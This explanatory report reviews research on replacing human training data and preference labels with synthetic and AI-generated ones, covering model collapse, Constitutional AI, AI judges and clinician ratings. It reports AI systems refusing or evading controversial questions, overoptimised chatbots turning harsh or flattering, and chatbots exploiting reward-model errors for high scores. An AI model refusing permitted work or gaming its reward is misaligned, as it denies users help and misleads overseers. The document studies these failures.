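The way the models generated text probably sped up the collapse. The researchers used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that error rose faster when its models chose their most probable words more often.

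They objected mainly to the replacement of old data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories and had each generation write a new dataset of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error rose with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier data, error stayed level or fell. Dataset size alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

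Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain this with linear regression, where they can calculate the squared error exactly. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If data accumulates, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives, and its noise adds only 1/i² of the first model's error. The sum of 1/i² never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model.

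| What the developer does | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old data with the same amount of new synthetic data | 10 | 100 |
| Replaces old data with ever more synthetic data | about 2.9 | about 5.2 |
| Keeps all old data and adds synthetic data | about 1.55 | about 1.63 |

The first model's error is 1 in each case, so accumulation still increases error, but only by a limited amount. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) notes that the method uses all the data without distinguishing real from synthetic, so developers do not need to know which texts are which.

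Accumulation worked less well in an experiment with photographs of faces, where it slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

Accumulation is closer to how developers pretrain models. They keep old text when they collect new text, and their datasets have grown. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The experiment is harsher than practice in one respect, because no new human writing is added.

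But neither experiment models a changing world, and archived text goes out of date just as old labels do. Shumailov and colleagues therefore recommend preserving access to the original data and continuing to add new text that wasn't generated by language models.

An experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues also complicates the claim that the original data must be human. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories they treated as real data, yet this fixed source outside the loop was enough to keep the models stable.

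### How much human data is enough

Theorists disagree about how much synthetic data a model can be trained on without harming its performance. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Collapse can be worse in larger models if the synthetic data differs substantially from the real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites this line of work for the claim that a synthetic share as low as 0.1% can stop a model from improving.

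Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* compares models trained on a mix of real and synthetic data with models trained on the same amount of purely real data, and counts a lasting shortfall in performance as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that keeps growing. A chatbot that stayed slightly worse than one trained entirely on human text, but never deteriorated, would meet only the first definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on the confusion around the term, adds that a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent runaway error but isn't necessary.

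*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood fitting can remain accurate when data accumulates across generations, even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples each generation needs grows only slowly with the number of generations. The paper also constructs artificial cases, outside its assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Accumulation may also fail if the synthetic data has a consistent slant. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier theory in which a model eventually degenerates when its developer keeps all old data but adds no new human data. That theory includes temperature, a setting that makes generated text more or less predictable than the model's own estimates. Each generation can therefore distort the data in the same direction, whereas the regression only adds random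 noise, which probably explains the different results.

Marchi and colleagues then calculate how much new human data would guarantee stability. The amount depends on δ, the share of the rarest outcome in the human data. At the neutral temperature setting, their condition requires more than 2/δ² human examples for each synthetic one. If the rarest outcome has a 1% share, that is over 20,000 to one, and halving the share quadruples the ratio.

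No developer could meet this condition, and probably none needs to, because the theorem gives a sufficient amount of data and does not show that less would fail. The useful finding is that protecting rarer cases takes more outside data. "Human data" in the theorem means data from any fixed external source, whether or not a person wrote it.

Evidence from large-scale pretraining is more reassuring. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports no degradation when models trained on natural text mixed with synthetic rephrasings of existing text. Textbook-style synthetic text did produce patterns like those in the collapse literature. Rephrasings may have done less harm because they retain much of what a person originally wrote. The study covers only one round of training on synthetic data, so it cannot rule out damage that builds up over several rounds.

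*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends limiting the share of synthetic data by type of task: 60% to 90% of the total for low-risk creative work, 30% to 50% for following instructions, and no more than 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These limits fit the claim that people matter most where mistakes are dangerous, but they are recommendations and not evidence for that claim.

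Any such limit requires a developer to know where its data came from. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data or has labels for it. A contractor who secretly submits a chatbot's answer as human work makes that knowledge less reliable.

### What selection does to variety

In practice, people often choose which synthetic output to keep, a step missing from the work described so far. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the one a user enlarges may end up in a public dataset. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when models train repeatedly on outputs chosen this way.

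They use the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options. When each choice is among a very large number of candidates, the share of answer x in the model's output changes like this from one round to the next:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r}}$$

Suppose two replies about ibuprofen start out equally common and one scores 0.1 higher, so that 52.5% of raters prefer it. After 10 rounds it makes up 73% of the output, and after 50 rounds over 99%, even though 47.5% of raters preferred the other reply.

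Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of this process have the same result as RLHF with a penalty τ of 1/t, so selection improves the model by the raters' standard. The improvement in each round depends on how much the answers still differ in score, and selection steadily removes those differences until only the top-scoring answers remain. In theory, variety that doesn't affect the score survives, though with finite samples chance would gradually remove that too.

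They tested this on small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of human selectors. When the score rewarded resemblance to an aeroplane, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the score instead rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the output still became increasingly uneven across classes, because some were easier for the classifier to recognise. Similarly, a rater who simply prefers fluent answers might disadvantage Swahili if the chatbot is less fluent in it.

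Using real photographs for two thirds of the training data kept the classes roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

People's tastes may also shift towards whatever a model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this shift to the simulation. The model's output went from about 10% aeroplanes to more than 95% in 20 rounds when the starting preference was for aeroplanes, and moved towards cats when it was for cats. With 90% real photographs in each round, the classes stayed close to equal from either starting point.

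They also looked for a cheaper mixture that would keep each of four "rare" classes above 8% of the output. They assumed that real examples of these classes cost 25 to 30 times as much as the cheapest examples.

| Real data in each round | Relative cost | Smallest share of a protected class |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, spread evenly | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| 80%, spread evenly | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| 33%, concentrated on what was at risk | 44,043 | 8.4% |

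The targeted mixture met the goal at a cost about a third lower than the 80% mixture. The costs are invented and the classes are objects and animals such as trucks and frogs, but the result suggests that developers may get more protection from spending on a few well-chosen Swahili speakers than on a large general workforce.

Real data protects a model less well when people maliciously select which generated outputs it is trained on. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from this kind of selection.

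### From training text to preference labels

Collapse can also occur in training after pretraining. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems and estimated how well it had mastered individual skills. The model improved at some things it already did well, such as problems about money, and got worse at some it did badly, such as algebra and scheduling.

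They addressed this by finding the model's weak skills and generating problems aimed at them. On four reasoning benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 71.1% at the start, 71.9% after training on human data and 72.9% with the targeted synthetic data. Simpler synthetic methods mostly did slightly worse than human data. A stronger model checked the answers throughout, and the questions had definite answers, so the result is weak evidence about tone or local custom.

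Most of this research concerns the text that models learn to imitate, not preference labels. It supports the view that models need some human data, especially on rare and new subjects, but not that they need a large standing workforce. Much of the data can come from archives or from people who write for their own reasons.

The argument is stronger for data workers who write replies than for those who compare them. A pharmacist who writes a Swahili reply about a new painkiller can restore something the model has lost. A rater who chooses between two replies cannot restore it if neither reply mentions it, and in the selection experiments, repeated choices of that kind narrow the output.

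Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) provide the nearest equivalent for preference labels in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They study repeated relabelling of the kind Anthropic and Meta used, in which the chatbot's own output determines which answers the reward model learns from. If the reward model is too simple to represent what people want, it has to trade accuracy on some answers against accuracy on others, and the chatbot's output can push the reward model towards errors that give the chatbot high scores. Retraining can then reinforce those errors instead of correcting them.

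Fresh labels do not necessarily solve this, because the failure can occur even in the basic version of the theory, where the labels are correct by definition. Gauthier and colleagues propose changing the training objective to account for how the chatbot's answers will alter the reward model, and report that this prevented the problem in a pipeline built on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

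## Experiments that replace human labels with AI labels

During training, a chatbot produces new answers that need judging, and a second model can judge them far more cheaply than people can. Researchers have trained otherwise similar chatbots on human labels and on AI labels, then asked people to compare their answers. These experiments are the most direct test of whether developers could do without human raters, although people still did part of the work in all of them.

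### How a model labels an answer

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. For the ibuprofen question, the judging model would receive instructions about what makes a reply good, possibly one or two worked examples, the woman's question, and two replies numbered 1 and 2. The prompt would end with a cue for the number of the better reply. The researchers would then read off the probability the model gives to each number. If it gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second, the label records both probabilities, which carry more information than a single choice between the replies.

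Models tend to favour replies in a certain position, so the researchers ask twice, with the order reversed, and average the results. If the judging model gives the cautious reply 80% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the label is 65%. They can also have the model write out its reasoning before it chooses. With the simplest instructions, this raised its agreement with people about summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. With detailed instructions, however, adding eight worked examples lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

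### Constitutional AI

The best-known early experiment came from Anthropic. Its first assistant, trained on crowdworkers' labels, often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The researchers kept the human labels for helpfulness and replaced those for harmlessness with AI labels based on 16 written principles. One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

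The training had two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests meant to provoke harmful replies, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. Four times, it criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and then rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. In the second stage, this model wrote two replies to each request, and a separate model labelled the better one according to a principle. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train one reward model.

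Crowdworkers then compared the finished chatbots and found the ones trained with AI labels significantly more harmless than the ones trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The chatbots trained with AI labels were also almost never evasive.

However, the human and AI labels weren't compared on quite equal terms. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who did the final test to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that dodged the question, but the workers who supplied the older human labels were given no such instruction. Nobody collected new human labels under the new instructions, so the experiment shows only that AI labels made with good instructions can beat human labels made with worse ones, not that a model recognises harm better than a person with the same instructions would. Still, AI labels have a large practical advantage, because a developer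 who finds a fault in the principles can rewrite them and relabel everything without hiring anyone.

Overoptimisation persisted without the human labels. Chatbots trained for too long became overly harsh, or ended most replies to provocative requests by assuring users that they were valued and cared for. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. When the judging model reasoned before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, so the researchers limited them to 40–60%, which made the chatbot's replies less extreme.

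People contributed less than before, but still a substantial amount. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the provocative requests, and a model generated the rest from examples. People also supplied every helpfulness label, wrote the principles and judged the final chatbots. Bai and colleagues chose the principles ad hoc for research and thought that a wider group should draw up any future set. They described their long-term aim as making human supervision as effective as possible, a more modest goal than removing it.

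### A direct comparison at Google

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so its results couldn't isolate the effect of the labels. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google came closer to isolating it. They fitted reward models to the same kinds of comparison, with either human or AI labels, and used each to train chatbots. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and holding a harmless one. The largest version of PaLM 2 supplied the AI labels, and the smallest was the chatbot in training. Human evaluators compared the results with a baseline that had learned only from example answers.

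| Measure | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the AI-trained chatbot's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Training on AI labels worked clearly better for harmlessness, with 12% of replies harmful compared with 24% for training on human labels.

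This last result counts against the claim that people matter most where mistakes are dangerous, but the human labels weren't a strong baseline. Lee and colleagues took them from Anthropic's earlier project, whose red-teaming data contained few examples of a skilful reply to a dangerous request. Evaluators also rated only whether each reply was harmless, so a chatbot could presumably do well by declining to answer.

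The judging model agreed with people about summaries 78% of the time, but the researchers tested it only on comparisons where the original rater had been highly confident. Those comparisons were probably easier than average, so the model may not be better than a typical human rater, even though people had agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time in the same dataset.

The smallest PaLM 2 model was a weak judge of summaries, agreeing with people only 62.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet evaluators preferred summaries from a chatbot trained on its labels to the baseline's 68% of the time. The figure for the largest judge was 71%, which was not significantly higher.

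Lee and colleagues also tested a version without a reward model, in which the judging model scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so no stored labels could go out of date. Evaluators preferred this version's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. For helpful conversation, the judge was the same model as the untrained chatbot, and the trained version still won 66% of comparisons against the baseline. If this worked as well for every task, developers would not need the weekly relabelling that Anthropic and Meta once paid for.

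These models are old now, and newer experiments have tried cheaper ways to produce labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to label comparisons automatically. In a small human evaluation, whether these labels worked better than the original human labels depended on the training method. With one method, people preferred the resulting model to one trained on 50,000 original labels in 76.2% of comparisons. With another, the resulting model lost to one trained on the original labels, though it clearly beat one trained on random labels.

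### The case for automation

The obvious argument for AI labels is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that they were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. They also found that agreement with people rose from 62.7% to 73.8% to 78.0% as the judging model got larger. Developers can therefore hope for better labels from each better model, while human raters show no similar trend of yearly improvement.

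Written principles are also easier to inspect than labels. Developers often keep their labels private, and Bai and colleagues point out that nobody could work out the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels even if they were public. Anyone can read 16 principles and object to one. Bai and colleagues also argue that AI already matches or exceeds people at some tasks and will do so at more. A person can't reliably judge work beyond their own ability, so developers will need other ways to supervise it.

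Human labels can be poor even on ordinary tasks. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes annotators who marked what text in several languages revealed about its speaker, such as the speaker's sex or vegetarianism. The labels they applied were nearly always right, but they often found only about half of the cases. A model caught some that they had missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that something didn't look vegetarian. The annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own, because people tend to drift towards a suggestion they have seen.

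The evidence for AI labels is good enough that anyone arguing for keeping human raters has to identify tasks where AI labels fail in a way that more AI labels won't fix. They can't rely on human judgment being better in general. Lee and colleagues made an exception for fields such as medicine, law and employment, where they thought trained human experts should remain the gold standard. This was a precaution, since they had not tested AI labels in any of those fields.

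### Random mistakes and consistent ones

The success of PaLM 2's weakest judge makes sense if its mistakes were mostly random. Suppose a cautious reply about ibuprofen is better than a hasty one, and each label is right 63% of the time. A single label is then unreliable, but if the mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 labels is right more than 99% of the time. A reward model does something similar when it combines thousands of related comparisons.

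Averaging many AI labels doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time. If the judge prefers longer replies and the hasty reply is longer, its hundredth label will be wrong for the same reason as its first. *ABC-Align* (2026) treats these persistent errors as the main problem with AI labels. A developer needs a trusted outside source to correct them.

AI judges have consistent preferences that people don't fully share. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain-prose replies with replies formatted in Markdown, which chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Two human annotators, who looked at 30 pairs, chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it between 74% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to measure the human preference precisely, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. A chatbot trained on such labels would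 probably learn to use formatting where it is unsuitable, such as bullet points in a reply to someone who has just been bereaved.

An AI labeller can score well on a standard test and still produce labels that make chatbots worse. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared possible AI labellers on RewardBench 2, which measures how well they pick the better answer. A small reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scored best, but in early experiments, chatbots trained with its scores as labels became significantly worse, so the researchers chose a labeller with a lower score. The benchmark can't have covered the mistakes that the chatbots learned from the reward model's labels.

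Safety labels are a particular worry because AI judges of harmfulness can do little better than chance on the unusual inputs that red teaming produces, according to earlier findings cited in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026). AI judges don't always fail on such material, since the good results on harmless conversation at Anthropic and Google also involved red-teaming requests. But a judge that does well on one set of attacks may do badly on unfamiliar kinds.

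Human raters also share biases, and more human labels won't average those away either. But where people's consistent mistakes differ from the model's, even a small number of human labels can reveal errors repeated across a very large number of AI labels.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, turn this idea into a training method. The developer has AI labels for a large set of comparisons, plus a small set that both people and the AI judge have labelled. Training normally minimises a loss, which measures how badly the chatbot fits the labels. Their method minimises a corrected version:

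$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI, large set}} - \left(L_{\text{AI, small set}} - L_{\text{human, small set}}\right)$$

The part in brackets estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss. Subtracting it removes the distortion, on average, from the whole dataset.

Suppose that an AI judge labels 100,000 pairs of replies and chooses the longer one in 70% of them. People also label 1,000 of these pairs. On those 1,000, the AI judge again chooses the longer reply 70% of the time, but people choose it only 55% of the time. The estimated bias is therefore 15 percentage points, and subtracting it gives a corrected preference for longer replies of 55%. If the developer instead mixed the 1,000 human labels in with the 100,000 AI labels, the combined figure would be 69.9%, and almost all of the bias would remain.

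The method can also adjust for old human labels. If the small set contains answers from an earlier model, the method gives more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to produce. When the current model is twice as likely as the earlier one to write each of the two answers, the pair gets a weight of four. Developers could therefore get more out of old labels, but only where the old answers resemble the new ones, so weighting a dataset with no Swahili would not provide evidence about Swahili.

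Xia and colleagues tested the method on summaries, short dialogues and the sentiment of film-review-style text, and report that it performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators. It reports that the corrected mix of human and AI labels matched or beat full human labelling, and concludes that properly corrected AI labels can reliably replace extensive human labelling. Both methods still rely on people to reveal the bias in the AI labels, and both treat the human labels as correct.

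How much human labour this saves depends on how good the AI judge is. Suppose that, in the example, the judge disagrees with people only when it picks a longer reply that they rejected. The 1,000 checked pairs, combined with the AI labels, then measure the preference about as precisely as 1,900 human labels would on their own, so roughly half as many human labels are needed. *ABC-Align* cites a proof of a similar limit for evaluation. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no unbiased correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This limit is most relevant to the companies with the best models, because they have no better model to use as a judge.

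The correction is also least precise for rare cases. If 1% of the checked pairs are in Swahili, the developer has only ten of them. On the same assumptions, the estimate of the bias would typically be off by about 1 percentage point for the whole dataset and 11 points for Swahili. With a true bias of 15 points, the Swahili estimate would hardly be worth acting on. The developer can make it more precise by having people check far more Swahili pairs than the language's share of the data would suggest.

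### Sending only the hard cases to people

Developers can also ask people only about the comparisons that an AI judge is likely to get wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this in stages. A general-purpose model first labels every comparison, and the researchers fit a reward model to those labels. The reward model learns the most common patterns, so its scores tend to agree strongly with the labels on easy comparisons. If it gives two answers similar scores, or scores the one labelled worse higher, the AI label may well be wrong.

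The researchers rank all the comparisons in this way. They keep the labels at the top and reverse some of those at the bottom without asking anyone. People label a selection of the doubtful comparisons just above the bottom. The researchers then fit a new reward model to the corrected data and repeat the process. They report that this matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work, on one dataset of summaries and another of helpful and harmless conversations. Chatbots trained on the resulting labels did better than chatbots trained on all the human ones, perhaps because some of the human labels were careless.

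This is probably the strongest evidence that companies could cut most routine labelling without loss. A developer that now pays for 100,000 comparisons might need only 7,000. Those 7,000 would be harder than average, so the developer would need fewer but more skilled raters, which fits the move towards better-paid specialists.

The method can miss errors that the AI judge makes confidently and consistently. Suppose the judge always prefers replies recommending a painkiller that no Tanzanian pharmacy sells. The reward model would learn this preference and its scores would strongly support the wrong labels, so they would be classed as easy cases. Xu and colleagues have people check only a sample of the easy cases, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. Such a small sample should reveal a general misunderstanding of the task, but it could easily contain no Tanzanian questions.

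A related approach is to look for disagreement between models. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts concentrated on cases that several models labelled differently, and used them to improve the written labelling instructions. A few hours of their time produced better instructions than an earlier process that had taken months. But this approach too can miss errors that all the models share, and models trained on much the same text may share many errors.

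The amount of human checking should also depend on how often the AI is wrong. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model criticises the labels and people check the ones it finds suspicious. If the AI labels 85% of cases correctly, in principle people need to check only the other 15%. In practice the critic missed some errors, and models trained on the resulting labels fell short on all six datasets. A further 10% of human checking nearly closed the gap on four datasets and narrowed it on the other two. On this reasoning, the need for human labels shrinks as models improve, though someone still has to measure the error rate.

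### The last tenth of the human data

Replacing human work in stages shows how much each part of it contributes. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced human training examples, rather than preference labels, with synthetic ones. They used eight datasets for checking claims against a text or answering questions about a text. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic examples based on the same texts. Ashok and May kept the total number of examples constant while increasing the synthetic share, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each mixture.

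Performance fell only slightly until about 90% of the examples were synthetic. Replacing the final tenth reduced performance far more on almost all the datasets. A dataset of 5,000 examples that included 125 human ones reliably produced a better model than a purely synthetic dataset. The pattern held for other models and prompts, and for fact-checking in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian, although the number of human examples needed may differ between languages.

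Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing the first 4,500 of 5,000 human examples lowers accuracy by 2 points and replacing the last 500 lowers it by another 10. Replacing one of the last 500 then reduces accuracy 45 times as much, on average, as replacing one of the earlier examples. A company could dismiss most of the people who wrote the examples, notice little difference, and wrongly conclude that the rest were equally dispensable. The same pattern also undermines the claim that quality falls whenever developers reduce human feedback.

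Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples it takes to match the benefit of 200 human ones.

| Dataset | Median synthetic examples needed | Per human example |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (checking claims) | 237 | about 1 |
| ROPES (answering questions) | 6,006 | about 30 |
| WANLI (checking claims) | 16,905 | about 85 |
| FairyTaleQA (answering questions) | 36,901 | about 185 |

By these figures, a human example for WANLI is the better buy if it costs less than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. For FEVER, it can cost only slightly more. The estimates are rough, and individual results varied widely, but they suggest that the number of synthetic examples needed to match one human example depends on the task.

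It is unclear why the last few human examples help so much. The synthetic examples were about as varied as the human ones, but they copied more wording from the source text and their questions were longer. An analysis of the trained models' errors found no general explanation. Human test questions might have favoured models trained on similar human examples, but human data also helped when the researchers trained on some datasets and tested on another.

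Even the models trained without human examples depended on people. GPT-3.5 wrote their training examples by imitating human examples in its prompt, and based them on texts that were mostly written by people. People had also written the test questions. The experiment measured average accuracy on well-defined tasks. Ashok and May cite earlier research that found synthetic data less useful for more subjective tasks, so performance on tone, tact or local custom might fall sooner as AI examples replace human ones.

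A small requirement for each task can still add up to a large workforce. If a developer needed 125 human examples for each of 40 subjects in each of 50 languages, it would need 250,000 examples, and some would have to be replaced as medicines and laws changed. Nobody knows whether the figure of 125 applies to other tasks, but the experiment is compatible with a future in which companies want a little work from many kinds of people.

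### What AI judges miss in user feedback

All these methods need a way to tell whether the finished model has got worse, and developers increasingly use AI judges for this too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found a case where such a judge would give the wrong answer.

The researchers began with 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and programming, and good answers from OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote four faulty versions of each answer, planting an error in a different way each time, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without feedback about the error. The researchers also took 1,000 cases of real feedback from public conversations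 in English. They left out complaints that reflected one user's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan.

Feedback helped in every setting. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the planted errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the rate rose from less than half to about 80%. With real complaints, feedback raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. Even telling the models only that something was wrong helped a little.

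The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two versions of each answer. When Gemini 3 Flash had repaired the planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the version made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. It also preferred the versions made without feedback when the complaints were real.

This is not necessarily a mistake, since both versions may have fixed the error and one may be better written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the version with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not.

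| Faults and model making the repair | Judge chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 80.9% |
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 54% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 34% |

When the original and faulty answers differed only in the planted error, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. It was less reliable when the answers also differed in style. Feedback had led the models to make more substantive corrections and fewer changes to tone or layout, and the judge seems to have given too much weight to tone and layout.

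The judge also did better when it was much stronger than the model it was judging. On the planted errors that Qwen could fix only with feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the repaired answer about 81% of the time, compared with 67.6% for Qwen. On the errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix on its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better a judge than Gemini 3 Flash. This helps to explain the good results at Google in 2023, where a large model judged the answers of a small one. A company training the best model in the world has no stronger model to use as a judge, so results from smaller models may make AI feedback look safer than it is for the most capable models.

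The evidence is weaker for real users than for planted errors. A model decided whether each fault had been fixed, and the researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was good for planted errors at 0.81 but only 0.24 for real complaints, so the 34% figure is uncertain. The researchers also tested the feedback only for revising answers, not for training a model, though they expect the same pattern in training.

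Gemini 3 Flash wrote the planted-error feedback, so that feedback did not come from users either. The model had planted the errors itself and had their exact locations. The most reliable part of the study therefore shows the value of information that the model making the repair lacks, whoever supplies it. People often have such information, as the woman in Dar es Salaam does about her local pharmacy. She would also complain for free, so her case supports the need for human feedback but not for paid raters.

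A developer that cuts human feedback might not notice the damage. If it used an AI judge to compare its models before and after the cut, the comparison might show no loss, or even an improvement. Human evaluation would be difficult too, because the study's own annotators found it extremely hard to compare such long and technical answers. It would be better to test for particular faults, for example by checking whether the corrected command still deletes every account.

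Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that several layers of protection add little if they all fail in the same conditions. This is a general reason to worry about using similar models to train and test a chatbot. Suppose that an AI labeller misses 10% of dangerous errors. If a second AI check misses the same 10%, they all still get through. A human reviewer who misses 20% of dangerous errors, independently of the labeller, would let through only 2%, a fifth as many, despite being less accurate than the second AI check.

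## Studies of expert judgment on safety-critical conversations

A human reviewer is a useful second check on an AI labeller only if they can recognise a dangerous answer. In medicine and mental health, clinicians should be better at this than most people, and developers now pay them to write and rate chatbots' replies. But clinicians often label the same reply differently, so what a model learns can depend on which clinician labelled it.

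### OpenAI's work with clinicians

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had worked with it to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). They belonged to a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to questions about mental health. Others analysed the models' replies, rated how safe they were or advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations, and asked outside experts to review its definitions. It used the guides to train the model and measure the results. The new version went live on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

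Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations, comparing the new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran an automated test of how often the new and previous versions of GPT-5 followed its guides.

| Type of conversation | Replies rated by experts | Fall in undesired replies, by expert rating | Replies that followed the guides, by automated test |
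|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

The headline figure in OpenAI's report is a larger improvement, a 65% to 80% fall in undesired replies. This is the company's own estimate for real use of ChatGPT, compared with the August version of GPT-5. The automated test shows even larger improvements for two of the three types of conversation. For severe symptoms, the share of replies that broke the guides fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%.

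The experts may have seen less improvement because the baselines and conversations were different. But the model may also have learned to satisfy OpenAI's guides better than clinicians. That would be a mild form of overoptimisation, since the same guides shaped both the training and the test.

The expert ratings are good evidence that GPT-5 handled these conversations better than GPT-4o. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the clinicians, because the two models differ in many other ways.

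OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so 10,000 messages chosen at random would include about five. Even a large workforce reading random conversations would spend nearly all its time on other subjects. Clinicians can contribute much more if a person or software finds the relevant conversations first.

### What 74% agreement means

OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. These figures are hard to interpret by themselves, because two people who rarely object to anything will often agree by chance.

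Suppose two clinicians each judge the same 100 replies, and each accepts 80 and rejects 20. If they chose at random, they would both accept about 64 replies (80% of 80) and both reject about 4, so they would agree on 68. Now suppose they actually agree on 74, with 67 replies that both accept and 7 that both reject. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.74 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.19$$

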